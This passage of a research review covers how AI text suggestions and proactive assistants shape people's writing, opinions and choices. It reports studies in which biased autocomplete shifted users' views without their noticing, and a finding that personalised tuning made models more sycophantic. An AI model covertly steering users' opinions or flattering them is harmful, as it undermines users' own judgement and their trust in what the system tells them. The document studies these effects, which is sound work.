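*Interacting with next-phrase suggestions* (Bhat, Agashe and colleagues, 2022) studied 14 students and recent graduates in India who spoke English as a second language. Each participant reviewed one film without suggestions and then another with suggestions from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers had trained further on either favourable or hostile film reviews. Participants thought aloud as they wrote, and later explained their decisions while watching a recording of the session. The researchers drew on a widely used model of writing by Hayes, which divides it into four processes: proposing an idea, putting it into words, typing the words and evaluating the result.

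Suggestions contributed to typing, wording and ideas. One writer typed "per" and accepted "perception", which only saved keystrokes. Another had planned to call a film "warm and funny" but saw "heartwarming" in a suggestion and preferred it. A third disagreed with the suggestion "but the writing is also pretty good", but took up its topic and said the writing was weird.

The effect depended on what the writer already had in mind. Writers with a sentence ready often replaced their wording with the suggested wording, but the researchers never saw anyone abandon an idea of their own for a suggested one. Writers who were still forming a sentence sometimes lost their train of thought. Writers who didn't yet have an idea were the most receptive, and some relied on the assistant for their next point. Because the editor showed suggestions when people paused, the suggestions often appeared before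 they had an idea of their own.

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process among 19 people in the United States and Britain. The participants wrote about the effects of social media using an assistant based on GPT-3, which the researchers had set to argue either for or against social media. Each participant and an interviewer then watched a replay of the writing session.

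According to this account, a suggestion first captures the writer's attention. One participant said, "Now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence." The writer then decides whether to include it. Participants found it easier to judge a finished sentence than to compose one, so many accepted sentences that they broadly agreed with, or that merely didn't contradict their argument. Finally, they changed the phrasing or added a personal example, but usually kept the sentence's main idea. Writers therefore start by considering whether they agree with the suggestion, rather than what they think about the subject.

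Rejecting a suggestion also takes attention, because the writer has to read it first. One participant typed quickly to stop suggestions from appearing. Others wrote counterarguments to suggestions they disliked, so the assistant still influenced their choice of topic. In the film study, one reviewer started by calling a film "okay-ish" but became so annoyed by repeated suggestions praising it that they wrote it was not good.

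Participants generally felt in control because they could delete or edit anything. But they could choose only among the suggestions they saw, and some realised during the replay that they had moved away from their original plan.

These interviews show how suggestions can affect writing, but not how often they do. Both studies also used strongly opinionated assistants, which probably provoked more disagreement than an ordinary email program would.

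### Shorter captions and stock phrases

In *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2020) tested the simplest kind of suggestion, the three words that a phone keyboard shows above its keys. They asked 109 people to write specific and accurate captions for 12 photographs. Each person wrote four captions with suggestions always visible, four with no suggestions and four with suggestions that appeared only when the keyboard's model was confident, which the researchers intended to be about half the time.

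To compare the wording, the researchers counted a word as predictable if the model ranked it among the three most likely next words before the writer had typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Unpredictable words | Captions with a typo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 14.6 | 6.7 | 17% |
| Shown when the model was confident | 13.4 | 5.8 | 6% |
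| Always shown | 13.9 | 5.6 | 6% |

People used about one fewer unpredictable word per caption when suggestions were always visible. In an exploratory analysis, they also used fewer adjectives, especially colours, so the captions may have lost some content as well as unusual wording. Showing suggestions half as often brought back little of the unpredictable wording.

The shorter captions are surprising because suggestions make long captions easier to type. Arnold and colleagues think a suggestion can lead people to skip a word. Someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" on the keyboard, taps it and leaves out "green". Of the captions typed without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where a suggestion could have caused such a skip.

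People made far fewer typos with the keyboard, although it lacked the automatic correction that most phones have. They also typed faster on average, though fast typists benefited less, and reported less physical and mental effort. But the keyboard's model was trained on captions of similar photographs, so its predictions may have been unusually apt. The researchers caution that the effects of commercial keyboards may differ in kind or size.

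Earlier research found that people treat suggested single words as predictions of what they are typing, but treat suggested phrases as ideas for what to say, according to *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input* (Buschek, Zürn and Eiband, 2021). Buschek and colleagues had 156 people write four short emails each, such as a birthday greeting to a manager, with zero, one, three or six phrases suggested at a time. The phrases were up to four words long and came from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on emails from the energy company Enron.

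| Phrases on offer | How often people accepted and kept one | Suggested words per email | Seconds per email |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 196 |
| 1 | 10% | 14.7 | 188 |
| 3 | 15% | 21.5 | 209 |
| 6 | 19% | 19.7 | 247 |

The emails averaged 46 words, so suggestions supplied almost half the text when people could choose from three phrases. People accepted more suggestions when they were offered more phrases, but reading them took more time. They wrote significantly more slowly with six phrases than with one or none. They wrote slightly faster with one phrase than with none, but that difference could be due to chance.

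About 40% of the participants were native English speakers. The non-native speakers used more suggested words, 21 per email compared with 14, and the number of phrases offered had a larger effect on how often they accepted one. When one phrase was offered, their average time fell from 234 to 215 seconds, while that of native speakers rose from 140 to 148, but these differences were not statistically reliable either. Non-native speakers were also more likely to say they had used phrases they would not have used on their own, and they felt a weaker sense of authorship. Still, the typical participant in each group agreed that they were the author.

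With suggestions, the emails' wording seemed closer to that of an office template. Phrases from "let me know if you have any questions" were three to ten times as common with suggestions in one scenario, whereas birthday phrases such as "have a lovely day" were 14 times as common without them. The researchers picked these examples from the top of a ranked list, so the typical change must have been smaller. They did not measure how similar the emails were to each other, so we don't know whether offering six phrases led to more varied emails than offering one, or just to more borrowed text.

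In the film study, reviewers wrote longer and more detailed sentences without suggestions. When they had suggestions, they often wrote short judgements on one aspect of the film, and two people described the acting as "top-notch". But everyone reviewed a film without suggestions first and then a different film with them, so tiredness or the film itself could explain part of the change.

### Indian and American writers

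Texts can be predictable without being similar, because a word can be predictable in one person's text and absent from another's. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, compared people's texts directly. They asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and to email a manager asking for two weeks' leave. Some wrote without AI, while others received suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o.

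The most common food suggestions included pizza and sushi, and the most common festival suggestion was Christmas. In an earlier check, the researchers found that GPT-4o offered Indian suggestions when the preceding text gave an Indian context, but otherwise defaulted to Western ones. A writer who has typed only "My favourite festival" may therefore see Christmas. As in the previous section, the assistant fills in what the user hasn't said, but here its default comes from a different population.

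With suggestions, essays by people from the same country became more similar to each other, and the Indian participants' essays became more like the Americans'. The researchers also read the essays and found that Indian writers described their own food and festivals more generically, as an outsider might. The study is evidence that both wording and content changed, but it doesn't show whether anyone's tastes changed, or whether an Indian participant who chose pizza would have named another dish without suggestions.

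The sample is small. Only 24 Indians wrote alone, but they produced 1,104 pairs of essays because the researchers compared each person's essay with everyone else's on the same topic. The researchers' t-tests treat these pairs as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are.

Suggestions also cut the average time per task, from 278 seconds to 180 for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 for Americans (30%). Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that Americans benefited more, because Indians had to accept more suggestions to achieve their gain. Suggestions supplied 53% of the Indians' text and 42% of the Americans'. But this comparison measures the benefit per suggestion, and people who write in a second language may find more suggestions worth using.

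The researchers also argue that the suggestions suited Indians less well, because Indians edited them in 64% of tasks and Americans in 59%. That gap is smaller than its margin of error, so the evidence that Indians benefited less is weaker than the evidence that the suggestions made Indian writing more Western.

Writers accept some kinds of suggestion more readily than others. In *When Stereotypes GTG*, Baumler and Daumé (2026) had 414 people write short stories, some of them with single-word suggestions that either followed or contradicted gender stereotypes, such as "he" or "she" for a doctor. People rejected suggestions that contradicted the stereotype much more often than those that followed it. In some scenarios, suggestions that contradicted the stereotype increased the number of stories that did the same, but these stories never became the majority.

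This study, which measured content, suggests that assistants can reinforce a common choice more easily than reverse it. If this also holds for other subjects, writers will replace many of an assistant's unusual suggestions with familiar ideas, so their writing will gain less variety than the suggestions contain.

### Topics and opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write, in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone, a third used a GPT-3 assistant set to argue that social media is good, and a third used one set to argue that it is bad. Participants then answered a survey about their own views, and 500 other people judged the opinion in each sentence.

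Both assistants roughly doubled the odds that a sentence supported the view the assistant promoted. The average opinion shifted by about 0.5 standard deviations in the posts and about 0.2 in the survey. In the survey, 45% of people who had used the positive assistant said that social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The assistants therefore seem to have changed what people wrote more than what they believed.

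The shift towards the assistant's side was larger among people who finished in under 160 seconds, perhaps because participants were paid and may have accepted suggestions just to finish quickly. But those who spent four to six minutes also shifted, by 0.34 standard deviations. Participants wrote 63% of sentences entirely by themselves and accepted about 12% whole, so most of the text was not copied from the assistant.

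Few people noticed the bias. Only 10% of those the assistant agreed with said that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those it disagreed with. The film reviewers' behaviour suggests that the assistant may most influence people who mildly disagree with it. Reviewers who shared its opinion didn't notice its bias, and those who strongly disagreed mostly resisted it, but some with milder opinions moved towards its view. One of them believed that the suggestions reflected what people on the internet thought of the film, and became more critical as the review went on.

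To find out which ideas people took from the suggestions, *Reactive Writers* also analysed 1,291 of the session records that Jakesch and colleagues had collected. A language model sorted the text into 20 topics. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote alone, while those with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections. Jakesch and colleagues had assigned people to assistants at random, so these differences are good evidence that the suggestions changed what people wrote about.

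The suggestions also affected the text that people wrote themselves. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that the topic appeared in the essay by about four, and the odds that the participant wrote about it in their own words by 1.65. But these figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had written, so someone who had already mentioned bullying was more likely to see suggestions about bullying.

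*Reactive Writers* also reports that people with an assistant covered a narrower range of topics. The evidence is a two-dimensional chart of sentence embeddings, which has the same weakness as the chart of time metaphors in *Artificial Hivemind*. The two assistants influenced people's writing in different directions, so the assisted essays could be varied overall even if those written with each assistant were similar.

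The effect on opinions extends beyond social media. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024), in *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, ran two experiments with 2,582 people in all. Both the participants' texts and their answers in a later survey moved towards the assistant's position, and most participants were unaware of the bias. The issues included the death penalty and whether people with criminal convictions should vote, and the shift was roughly half a point on a five-point scale, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026. Naaman, a co-author, told Scientific American that the researchers had tried warning people about the bias before the task and telling them about it afterwards, but "nothing helped".

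### How long do the shifts last?

Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people shortly after the writing task, as did Williams-Ceci and colleagues, so the results could reflect a brief change in what came to mind. The best recent evidence on how long the effects last comes from research on chatbots rather than text suggestions. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service that used DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, and recruited American voters to use it for about three months.

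In a preliminary test, they paid users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which presented it favourably to some users and in a balanced way to others. The favourable version shifted opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, similar to what Jakesch and colleagues found with inline suggestions on the same subject. Three weeks later the shift was still 0.10 standard deviations.

In the main experiment, the chatbot argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, but only when the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. After eight weeks, opinions had moved by 0.03 standard deviations. A single conversation openly devoted to the subject moved them by 0.36.

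One reason for the small effect is that the subject rarely came up. Even after the researchers added economic news and prompts to encourage discussion of basic income, 40% of the users assigned to this chatbot never had a conversation that mentioned it. Even if the whole effect came from the other 60%, their average shift was only about 0.06, so brief mentions must also be less persuasive than a full discussion.

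Unlike these brief mentions, inline suggestions always concern what the person is writing about. Someone drafting a post on basic income would see suggestions about it at nearly every pause. But most everyday writing isn't about political issues, so the total effect on people's views could still be small. None of the experiments with inline suggestions followed people's writing for weeks, so they can't show whether people keep using stock phrases when they go back to writing alone.

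Most of these experiments also used old models. *Reactive Writers* appeared in 2026, but its assistant was based on GPT-3, and companies have replaced even GPT-4o several times since Agarwal and colleagues tested it. Suggestions have become longer too. In Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*, Naaman notes that autocomplete offered only short completions three years ago, whereas Gmail now offers to write entire emails. Baumler and Daumé cite earlier research in which paragraph-length suggestions influenced opinions more than shorter ones did. Better models might increase these effects by writing more persuasive text, or reduce them by following the writer's direction more closely.

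### Do people deliberate less?

The experiments show that suggestions change wording and content, but give only indirect evidence about how much people think about what they write. Arnold and colleagues found that suggestions reduced mental effort by about one point on a seven-point scale. People may have thought less about the photograph, or they may only have spent less effort on spelling and finding the right keys.

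On average, people with an assistant in *Reactive Writers* took about 31% of their text from it but finished only 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds of a roughly 250-second session. The researchers estimated that people who wrote alone would have seen suggestions for 72 seconds, based on when they paused. They attribute the difference of about 40 seconds to reading and judging suggestions.

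These people were probably still thinking, but they spent part of the time evaluating the assistant's ideas instead of developing their own. This could be worthwhile for a writer who is stuck. One participant said that suggestions about misinformation and hate speech had prompted a line of thought they wouldn't have reached alone. In Buschek and colleagues' study, 22% of participants mentioned inspiration as a benefit, while 5% complained of distraction. Help with phrasing may also let second-language writers focus more on their argument.

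A direct test would record what people intend to say before showing them any suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask participants for their opinions in advance, because stating an opinion might have made them more committed to it. That commitment might help people say what they meant to say, since the film reviewers kept the ideas they already had. A later section covers tools that offer help only after the writer has acted.

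## What changes when an assistant acts before it is asked?

Text suggestions appear after someone has begun to write. A proactive assistant can begin the task itself, for example by drafting a birthday message nobody asked for. It therefore predicts that the user wants to send a message, as well as how they would word it.

*Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* (Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers also call simple reminders "proactive". A reminder only repeats what the user entered, but an assistant that acts on a goal has to work out what the goal is.

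### How a proactive assistant works

Coco, a desktop assistant that Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) present in *Deep Personalization*, goes through six steps:

1. It observes the user's screen, mouse and keyboard, and discards screenshots that barely differ from the last one it kept.
2. A language model on the user's own computer writes a short note about the recent activity and infers the user's immediate goal.
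3. The same model decides whether help would be welcome, and gives a reason.
4. If the answer is yes, a second agent prepares the help, using the notes and anything relevant in Coco's long-term memory.
5. Coco shows a suggestion, which the user can open, dismiss or rate.
6. Coco treats the response as evidence about whether it was right to step in, and adjusts.

Other assistants may ask a question at the fifth step, or carry out the task without asking.

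If Coco learned only from reactions to its suggestions, it could avoid rejection by staying silent. It therefore also searches past activity for signs that the user needed help, such as repeating the same operation or turning to an AI system, and counts its silence at those times as a mistake. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that these signs don't confirm that the user wanted help. A user may repeat an operation because they prefer to do it by hand.

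Ten people used Coco on their own computers for a week. The researchers scored it with

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of suggestions that users marked as helpful, $FP$ the number they marked as unhelpful or dismissed unread, and $FN$ the number of times they had to ask for help while Coco was silent. The average score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 over the week. For a single user with those scores, Coco would have gone from about eight mistakes for each helpful suggestion to about two. On the first day, six of the ten people received no helpful suggestions, but all six did later.

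The score can also rise when a user stops asking for help, because this lowers $FN$. The user may have stopped because Coco met their needs or because they got used to waiting for it. Shao and colleagues note that $FN$ may miss some of the help that people wanted. To protect privacy, they collected only these three kinds of event, so the score can't be used to tell which reason applies.

They did examine what Coco learned from one of the researchers. By the second day, Coco had learned to offer help when "TODO" appeared on the screen. By the fifth, it offered help when the user was filling in a TODO but not when they were reading through the document. By the seventh, it helped when new text was missing but stayed silent when the user was adding material they had already checked.

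In a larger test, a language model played four kinds of user. The table shows Coco's scores before and after it adapted, with one of the models the researchers tried.

| Simulated user | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automation first | 0.04 | 0.52 |
| Eager, hands-on | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| Learning-oriented (wants help only when stuck) | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| Reserved | 0.18 | 0.21 |

Almost all of the improvement in this test was among the automation-first and eager users, who wanted help. Coco got hardly any better at serving people who mostly wanted to work alone, and its rate of false alarms, or offers of help that nobody needed, rose from 5% to 25%. Shao and colleagues call this increase slight and point out that the original model hardly ever offered help.

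### How much initiative do people want?

Assistants have little information about how much a new user will let them do without asking. Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, tried to solve this problem by training an assistant on simulated people. They used GPT-4.1 to write a week of activities for each of 1,000 fictional profiles based on US census statistics. At suitable moments an assistant proposed an action, and the simulated person said whether it was appropriate and how they would have preferred the assistant to behave.

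The researchers sorted the reactions into five kinds of preference:

- when the assistant may interrupt
- which areas of life matter most to the person
- how much control the person keeps, for example "Always ask before purchases over $50"
- how the assistant should phrase things
- how its behaviour should change with the situation

The simulated people expressed all these preferences in reaction to the assistant's proposals, so preferences about anything it didn't raise could not enter the data this way.

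In the simulation, training on 100 people instead of 10 improved the assistant's timing, but going from 100 to 1,000 brought no overall gain. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the additional people may have expressed much the same preferences as the others. The assistant's decisions about when to interrupt agreed with the simulated users 88% of the time when GPT-4.1 played them, but 55% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 40% with Llama 3.1 70B.

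The researchers then showed 34 real people illustrated everyday situations, each with two possible responses from an assistant. Participants chose the personalised response 62% of the time. But the assistant had personalised these responses for fictional people, so the result doesn't show that the assistant could match the participants' own preferences. In their explanations, participants objected to help that came "too early" or "too late", and they preferred responses that left them in control, such as asking before acting.

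The same people then went through ten more situations with an assistant that adapted to their feedback, one that did not, or one that alternated. Those with the adaptive assistant reported more trust and satisfaction on average, and often said that it became less disruptive. Some people with the fixed assistant noticed that their ratings seemed to have no effect. The groups were too small for firm comparisons, and the situations were imagined, so no one risked real money or friendships. Zargham and colleagues report that users typically want an assistant to take little initiative at first and accept more as they become familiar with it. Ten imagined situations can't show how much more they would accept.

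Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested their system, *ProAgent*, outside the laboratory. It runs on smart glasses and a phone, and infers what people need from video, sound, movement and location. It might show the next train time as the wearer nears a station, or compare prices when they look at a product for long enough. Twenty people recorded 92 hours of daily life, then watched the videos and marked when help would have been acceptable. In a separate part of the evaluation, 85% of 20 participants were satisfied with ProAgent and willing to use it every day.

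People can find help acceptable even if they wouldn't have asked for it. The participants' descriptions of useful help also followed a list of 20 common services, such as price lookups and transport times. The recordings are therefore a good test of whether ProAgent offers a familiar service at the right moment, but they are poor at showing whether the person wanted something that wasn't on the list. ProAgent also offered one person a familiar service they didn't want, comparing prices for cheap everyday items when they wanted comparisons only for expensive ones.

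### Dots and Muse

Proactive assistants are now consumer products. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta (2026), it can make suggestions unprompted and act on details that a person mentioned only once. For example, it can turn a saved recipe video into a shopping list, suggest a dinner party menu and remember guests' dietary restrictions. It asks before it sends an email or buys anything, and keeps a log of what it has done and plans to do. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That figure does not measure how often people let Muse act.

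OpenAI launched its own assistants, called Dots, later the same month. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that they "find ways to help before you ask". A Dot might spot an unexpected rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal. It might also notice that a television the user recently bought has dropped in price, check the shop's policy and start a refund request once the user approves. Keverenge (2026) reports in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent that never clocks out* that Dots can suggest the next steps in a piece of work and complete them, but ask before taking sensitive actions.

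OpenAI at first limited Dots to its expensive plans. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave two reasons: Dots need a lot of computing power, and a small launch would help the company and its users learn how people use them. On 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to its Plus plan worldwide. This greatly increased the number of people who could use a Dot, but we can't infer from this how many do.

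Both companies require approval for the most consequential steps, but by then the assistant has made many smaller choices. Someone who approves a dinner menu has not seen the menus that Muse rejected. An assistant can also ask a question and then proceed without an answer. According to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*, an earlier OpenAI product needed the user's input to pay for a shopping basket, but in some other cases it could go ahead if the user didn't reply.

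### Does anticipation displace deliberate expression?

One argument that it matters whether an assistant waits to be asked is that people often form a want by trying to state it. Someone who begins a message to an old friend with "I just wanted to say" may discover by the end of the sentence that they want to apologise. An assistant that correctly predicted what they had in mind at the start would have drafted a friendly greeting. If they sent it, they would save some typing but miss the chance to find out what they wanted to say.

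The assistant may then record the accepted guess as a preference. When a user engages with one of Coco's suggestions, Coco keeps its whole note, including its guess about the user's goal, as an example of a correct output. But someone can welcome a suggestion even if Coco misread why they needed it. Coco also stores its notes in long-term memory whether or not it offers help, and derives general statements about the user from them. It uses these statements to make later guesses, so some of its evidence about a user consists of its own earlier inferences.

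How much an assistant should learn from an accepted guess depends on what else the user would have accepted. Suppose an assistant starts out thinking that its user, Omar, is equally likely to prefer standard or personal greetings, and it offers him a standard draft. People who prefer standard greetings accept such drafts 95% of the time. People who prefer personal greetings still accept them 80% of the time, because the drafts are quick and good enough. Suppose also that when people write their own messages, 90% of those who prefer standard greetings use one, compared with 30% of the others. The table shows how each piece of evidence should change the odds that Omar prefers standard greetings.

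| What Omar does | Calculation | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts a standard draft | 0.95 / 0.80 | Multiplies them by 1.19 |
| Rejects a standard draft | 0.05 / 0.20 | Divides them by 4 |
| Writes a standard greeting himself | 0.90 / 0.30 | Multiplies them by 3 |

After five accepted drafts, the odds should be about 2.4 to 1. An assistant that treated each acceptance as if Omar had written the message himself would put them at 243 to 1. It would keep offering standard greetings, Omar would keep accepting most of them, and the record would look increasingly convincing. These numbers are invented, but the error arises whenever people accept things they wouldn't have chosen.

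The assistant that Xuan and colleagues built avoids this mistake. It adjusts to a user only when they reject a proposal, ignore it or rate it low. But the adjustments fade without further feedback, and the assistant goes back to the behaviour it learned from the simulated population. Everyone who accepts whatever it offers therefore gets the same treatment.

Shao and colleagues warn that continual adaptation may reinforce unwanted patterns or fit a passing phase too closely, and recommend letting users inspect, correct and reset what the system has learned. These controls would help people who know that the system has learned something wrong about them, but would do less for someone who accepted a guess before working out what they wanted, because they would have nothing to compare it with.

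Only parts of this argument rest on measurements. The experiments with text suggestions showed that a suggestion can supply an idea when the writer has none yet. Coco's design confirms that at least one assistant treats engagement as evidence that its guess was right. But the claim that this cycle narrows what people want or choose over months does not yet rest on measurements. The scores for Coco measure the timing of its help, while Xuan and colleagues also measured satisfaction, trust and how well the assistant identified preferences. Neither study compared the variety of people's choices with and without the assistant. According to Zargham and colleagues, the standard usability questionnaires were validated only for systems that wait for a request, and often don't measure whether people feel in control of unsolicited actions and feel they have consented to them.

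### What delegation can give back

One reply is that delegating small choices frees attention for larger ones. Meta says Muse takes on work "so people can focus on what matters to them". The argument is convincing for internet bills, since few people learn anything about themselves by comparing price plans. But none of these evaluations tested whether people spend the time they save on choices that matter more to them.

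The reply also assumes that the assistant can identify which choices are small. A birthday message takes a minute to write but may be the only contact two friends have all year. Coco did learn one such boundary from a creator who used it and wanted help with missing text but not with adding checked material. But a writer still has to decide what the missing text should say, so this user was delegating some of the work most central to the argument.

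Another reply is that many people never express a want because they don't know that anyone could meet it. Simo, an OpenAI executive, argues in *A new paradigm of proactive, steerable AI* that chatbots require users to give specific instructions and to understand what AI can do. In Axios' *With new app, ChatGPT prompts you* (2025), she says that proactive assistants could give everyone the kind of support that only the wealthy have been able to afford. Someone who doesn't claim a refund because they don't know the shop refunds price differences isn't exercising judgement. An assistant that claims it for them adds to what they can do and takes away little or no deliberate expression. This reply doesn't extend to an assistant that writes to a friend for someone who already knows how to do it.

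Rejecting a poor proposal can also clarify what someone wants. A draft that sounds like a greetings card may make Omar realise that he wanted to say something personal. In the example above, a single rejection gives the assistant as much evidence as eight acceptances, but in the opposite direction. The participants who compared responses for Xuan and colleagues could explain clearly what was wrong with the ones they disliked. However, the researchers had asked them to explain, whereas a user can dismiss a notification without a reason.

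An assistant's mistakes can help people discover what they want, but only when its proposal is bad enough to reject. A merely acceptable draft doesn't prompt the same reflection. More accurate assistants will presumably write fewer bad drafts, so they will help people less in this way.

### One birthday message, three designs

Suppose Omar's friend Lena turns 40 on Friday. They shared a flat in their twenties and haven't spoken since the spring. Omar's assistant finds the date in his calendar.

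If the assistant asks first, it might write, "Lena turns 40 on Friday. What would you like to say to her?" Omar has to think about Lena to answer. He remembers the flat and writes that he still has her saucepan. But he may be busy and ignore the question, and then Lena hears nothing. The wording also matters. "Shall I wish her a happy birthday?" already contains the message, so Omar can answer it without thinking of anything to say.

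If the assistant proposes a message, Omar sees "Happy 40th, Lena! Hope you have a wonderful day" and a button to send it. He may find it stiff and write about the saucepan instead. Or he may send it because nothing is wrong with it. As with text suggestions, he may check only whether he agrees with it, and he probably does hope Lena has a wonderful day. Muse asks before it sends an email, so it would have to stop at this point.

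If the assistant acts, Lena gets the message at eight in the morning, and Omar finds out when she thanks him. He can tell the assistant not to do it again, but he can't take the message back without embarrassment. If Lena is pleased, he has little reason to object.

| Design | What Omar has to do | What the assistant can learn from | If Omar does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask first | Decide what to say | His own words | Lena gets no message |
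| Propose | Judge a draft | An acceptance, an edit or a rejection | Lena gets no message |
| Act | Object afterwards | Whether he complains | Lena gets the standard message |

Acting without asking is the most reliable way to get Lena a message, which may matter more than the wording for someone who forgets every birthday. But it also gives the assistant the weakest evidence about what Omar wanted, because he might say nothing whether he liked the message, didn't mind it or never saw it.

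The choice of design should also affect variety across many users. People who answer an open question can draw on memories that nobody else has, while people who accept a draft send whatever the assistant predicts. This follows from how the designs work, but it would take a field experiment to show how large the difference is. But an assistant that had read ten years of messages between Omar and Lena might mention the saucepan without being prompted. Lena would then get a message unlike anyone else's, even though Omar had not thought about what to say to her.

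## Does personalisation restore variety?

An assistant that knows about the saucepan could help Omar send Lena a message that nobody else would send. If it then puts a shared memory into every birthday message he writes, his messages will differ from other people's but resemble each other. Personalisation can therefore increase variety between users while reducing it for each user.

Jost's measures separate the two. Suppose four people use an assistant to write birthday messages. Without personalisation, it gives each person the same four themes equally often: a joke about age, a shared memory, a compliment and a wish for the coming year. The table compares this with two ways of personalising.

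| What the assistant does | Themes within one user's messages (alpha) | Difference between users (beta) | Themes in all the messages (gamma) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same four themes | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Gives each user only their favourite of the four | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Gives each user two themes from their own life | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If an assistant gives each person only their favourite theme, and no two people share a favourite, their messages differ from each other as much as possible. But the messages as a whole are no more varied than before, and each person now sees one theme instead of four. Overall variety increases only if the assistant gets material from its users that it didn't already have, such as details of a running joke or an old flat.

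### What an assistant can learn about its user

Most commercial assistants personalise by adding text about the user to the hidden instructions that precede a conversation. Some of this text comes from stored memory of earlier conversations, which the software either summarises or searches for passages related to the new request. Memory can supply facts like the saucepan if Omar has mentioned them and the software selects them as relevant. Summaries lose most of his wording, which retrieved passages keep.

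An assistant can also be personalised with a profile based on a survey or on basic facts such as age and occupation. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment in which a language model turned questionnaire answers into a description. A score of 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task", which fits many people. An assistant with only this kind of information about Omar still has to guess what he wants, and its best guess moves from the average of all users to the average of people with similar profiles.

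Examples of the user's own writing contain more of their style, including word choice, rhythm and how they open a message. But they only cover situations the user has already written about. Omar's emails to his manager are little help in predicting how he would console a friend. If he wrote them with an assistant's help, they also contain some of the assistant's style.

Developers can also change the model itself. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on ratings of chatbot answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries, about 46 ratings per person. They trained it together with a small set of numbers for each user, which the software places before every prompt. Each user's numbers are a weighted mix of components that all users share, so the model can represent a person only as a blend of common tendencies. It also learns from the answers people preferred to read,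 which needn't resemble how they write.

Two years later, 530 of the same people talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred the personally tuned model to the original Llama and to a model that received a description of them in its instructions. But they liked it only slightly more than a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings. The difference may be small because people want much the same things from a chatbot, because 46 ratings are too few to show how they differ, or because their tastes changed in two years. Both kinds of tuning made the models wordier and more sycophantic (more inclined to agree with the user). If tuning changes every user's model in these ways, it could make their assistants more alike in manner.

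### When writers and assistants adapt to each other

An assistant that learns from its user's writing is learning from someone who may be picking up its habits. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, model this as a loop. They represent a style as a set of proportions, such as how often a writer uses each of several ways to join two clauses. Author $i$ has a current style $p_i$ and a preferred style $r_i$ that never changes, and uses an assistant with style $q_i$. In each round, the author moves part of the way towards a mixture of their preferred style and the assistant's:

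$$p_i \leftarrow (1-a)\,p_i + a\,\big[(1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda\, q_i\big]$$

The number $a$ sets how fast the author changes, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly they conform to the assistant. The assistant then moves towards a mixture of this author's writing and the average of everyone's, $\bar p$:

$$q_i \leftarrow b\,q_i + (1-b)\,\big[\rho\, p_i + (1-\rho)\,\bar p\,\big]$$

Here $b$ is how much of its old style the assistant keeps, and $\rho$ is the level of personalisation. At $\rho = 0$ every assistant learns from the same average, and at $\rho = 1$ each learns only from its own user.

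The loop settles when neither side changes any more. The author's style is then $p_i = (1-\lambda)r_i + \lambda q_i$, and the assistant's is $q_i = \rho p_i + (1-\rho)\bar p$. Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$(1-\rho\lambda)\,p_i = (1-\lambda)\,r_i + \lambda(1-\rho)\,\bar p$$

If all authors conform equally, the last term is the same for everyone and cancels out when we compare two of them:

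$$p_i - p_j = \frac{1-\lambda}{1-\rho\lambda}\,(r_i - r_j)$$

The fraction is the share of the original difference between two authors that survives.

| Level of personalisation ($\rho$) | Difference that survives if $\lambda = 0.5$ | Difference that survives if $\lambda = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 18% |
| 0.9 | 91% | 53% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

Unless personalisation is complete ($\rho = 1$), every update adds some of the average style to the assistant. The user adopts part of it, and the assistant then learns it again from the user's own writing. Even 10% shared learning eventually removes almost half of the difference between people who rely heavily on their assistants. With full personalisation, updates add none of the average style. The assistant then gradually comes to match its user, whose own preference pulls both of them back to the user's original style.

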